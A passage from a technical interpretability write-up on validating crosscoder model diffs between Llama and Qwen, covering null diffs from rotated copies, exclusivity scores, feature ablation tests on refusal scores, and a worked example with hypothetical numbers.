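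They infer that the penalty pushed information about tools back into the shared features, and conclude that the partition is a "filter", which concentrates the most model-specific information but doesn't isolate all of it. The two models in this experiment did differ in their ability to use tools, so a feature that becomes shared under a penalty is not necessarily a false positive.

To test for a difference in depth, researchers can hold Qwen's layer fixed and compare it with several layers of Llama. If the feature appears exclusive to Qwen against one Llama layer but shared with a later one, Llama probably forms the concept later. Chen and colleagues chose the pair of layers with the most closely correlated activations, which would be a better starting point than the middle layer of each model.

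### A diff with no real differences

Researchers can measure how many false results the method produces by comparing a model with a disguised copy of itself. They leave model A's activations as they are and create those of model B with a rotation $Q$ and a fixed shift $s$:

$$a^B(x) = Q\,a^A(x) + s$$

A rotation changes the coordinates of a vector but preserves lengths and angles. For example, rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), and both have length 5. If B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, every concept in A is also in B, at the same strength and on the same tokens, so any feature this null diff labels exclusive is a false positive.

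A null diff, which compares two identical copies of a model, would show which features a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder puts in its reserved partitions when the models do not differ. If those partitions contained about as many interpretable features for violence and hacking as in the real diff, the counts in the Llama and Qwen comparison would be poor evidence of a difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* passed a similar test on two identical copies of Llama, but its non-shared features could still acquire equal directions in both models, which reserved features cannot do.

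The null diff can also test the exclusivity score. A stitching map should recover $Q$ and $s$ almost exactly, so every feature with a clear steering effect should score 1. A score of 5 would mean the scoring has an error. The shift gives the map a bias, and if the code wrongly adds this bias to directions, the scores should get worse as the shift grows.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a related idea to single dictionaries. It compares features with artificial decoys called knockoffs, which have the same pattern of correlations as the real data but no true association with the outcome. The decoys show how often a feature would look important by chance. Without such a correction, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pick out about 30 of the 602 features flagged in Llama and Qwen even if none of them had any effect.

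A null diff is an imperfect comparison for the diff between Llama and Qwen. It has no real differences to fill the reserved places, so it may produce more false positives than the real diff. But the two copies also have the same tokens and divide concepts in the same way, so it may produce fewer. Diffing two models with the same design and training text but different starting weights would be a harder and more realistic test.

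Researchers should also check that the method can find a difference when there is one. They could remove a harmless concept, such as winter weather, from the copy's activations and see whether the diff assigns it to the original model.

### Removing one feature or a whole set

The tests so far examine what the models represent. To find out whether the corresponding features contribute to refusals, researchers have to intervene in the other model.

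Suppose a search has found several Llama features that together match an exclusive Qwen feature. Researchers can remove each one separately, then remove the whole set, and measure how far Llama's refusal score falls each time, not just whether the answer changes. If $\Delta(i)$ is the fall after removing feature $i$, and $\Delta(S)$ is the fall after removing the set, the useful comparison is

$$I(S) = \Delta(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\Delta(i)$$

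For the earlier example of five features that each contribute 0.2, $I$ is 1.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. For the feature with a backup, $I$ is 1.0 − 0 = 1, because removing either feature alone has no effect. $I$ can therefore be used to distinguish features whose contributions add up from features that replace one another.

Removing enough features can disrupt any model, so an essential control is to remove random sets of features with the same size and activity. Researchers should also check that the model still handles ordinary text normally, and test the chosen set on requests that were not used to select it.

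Effects may fail to add up for reasons other than a backup. When Shportko and colleagues steered with exclusive and shared features together, the best gain was 35 points, compared with 65 for one exclusive feature alone. They suspect that the overlapping directions interfered with each other. A value of $I$ far from zero is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that there is a backup.

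### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the test results to expect in the other model if each explanation is correct. The ablation predictions assume that the concept contributes to that model's refusals.

| Explanation | Linear probe | Search for features | Retraining | Similar features in a null diff | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterpart † | Fails | Fails | Stays exclusive | No | No effect |
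| Non-linear counterpart † | Fails | Fails | Stays exclusive | No | Little or no effect |
| Shared concept in a reserved place | Succeeds | One match, or none if the dictionary left it out | May become shared | Yes | One feature may be enough |
| Concept divided differently by the dictionary ‡ | Succeeds | Several features match together | Boundaries move | Yes | Set has more effect than one feature |
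| Concept active on different inputs | Succeeds on some text | One match with gaps | Stays exclusive | No | Affects different requests |
| Concept formed at another depth | Succeeds at another layer | Match at another layer | Shared at another layer | No | Effect at another layer |
| Concept distributed in the model ‡ | Succeeds | Several features match together | Probably stays exclusive | No | Set has more effect than one feature |

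No single test reliably separates the two explanations marked †. A flexible probe may find a non-linear counterpart, but it may also construct the concept itself. The best evidence for a counterpart would be a probe that is only slightly more flexible than a linear one, succeeds in the trained model, and fails in an untrained model.

The explanations marked ‡ are also hard to separate. Both predict that several features will match together and that the set will have more effect than any single feature. Retraining the dictionary can help, because divisions it creates should change more between runs than divisions in the model. But a concept distributed in the model may also look different each time. A null diff shows how often the dictionary divides a concept in two ways when the models don't differ, but it can't show which explanation is right for a particular feature.

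### A worked example

Consider the feature for cryptocurrency fraud that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen's partition. All the results below are hypothetical:

| Test | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in Llama | Explains 0.72 of the feature's activity | Qwen's own activations: 0.80; word list: 0.40; shuffled: 0 |
| Best single Llama feature | 0.30 | Random feature: 0.01 |
| Best three Llama features | 0.65 | Random three: 0.03 |
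| Four more training runs | Exclusive to Qwen in two, shared in two | – |
| Flagged features in a null diff | 180 in one partition | Real diff: 251 in Qwen's partition |
| Removing each of the three features from Llama | Refusal score falls by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 | Random feature: 0.01 |
| Removing all three | Refusal score falls by 0.16, from 1.0 | Random three: 0.02 |

The probe captures 90% as much in Llama as in Qwen (0.72 versus 0.80), and vocabulary alone explains much less. At the layer the diff sampled, Llama therefore represents most of what the feature responds to. A missing concept or a difference in depth would be a poor explanation for why the feature appears exclusive to one model.

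The three features might respond to financial fraud, cryptocurrency and high-pressure selling. Together they explain more than twice as much as the best one alone, so Llama's dictionary seems to split the subject among them. The split could come from the dictionary or from Llama itself. The feature that appeared exclusive became shared in half of the new runs, which favours the dictionary as the source. The null diff makes this more plausible, since it produced 72% as many flagged features without any real difference between the models.

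The separate effects of removing each of the three features add up to 0.15, almost the same as the effect of removing all three together, so there is no sign that these features back one another up. Together they account for only 16% of the refusal score. Most of Llama's refusal on requests about cryptocurrency fraud would have to come from something else, perhaps a general signal that a request is harmful. If removing all three had lowered the score by 0.80, with the same small individual effects, backups would have been a serious possibility.
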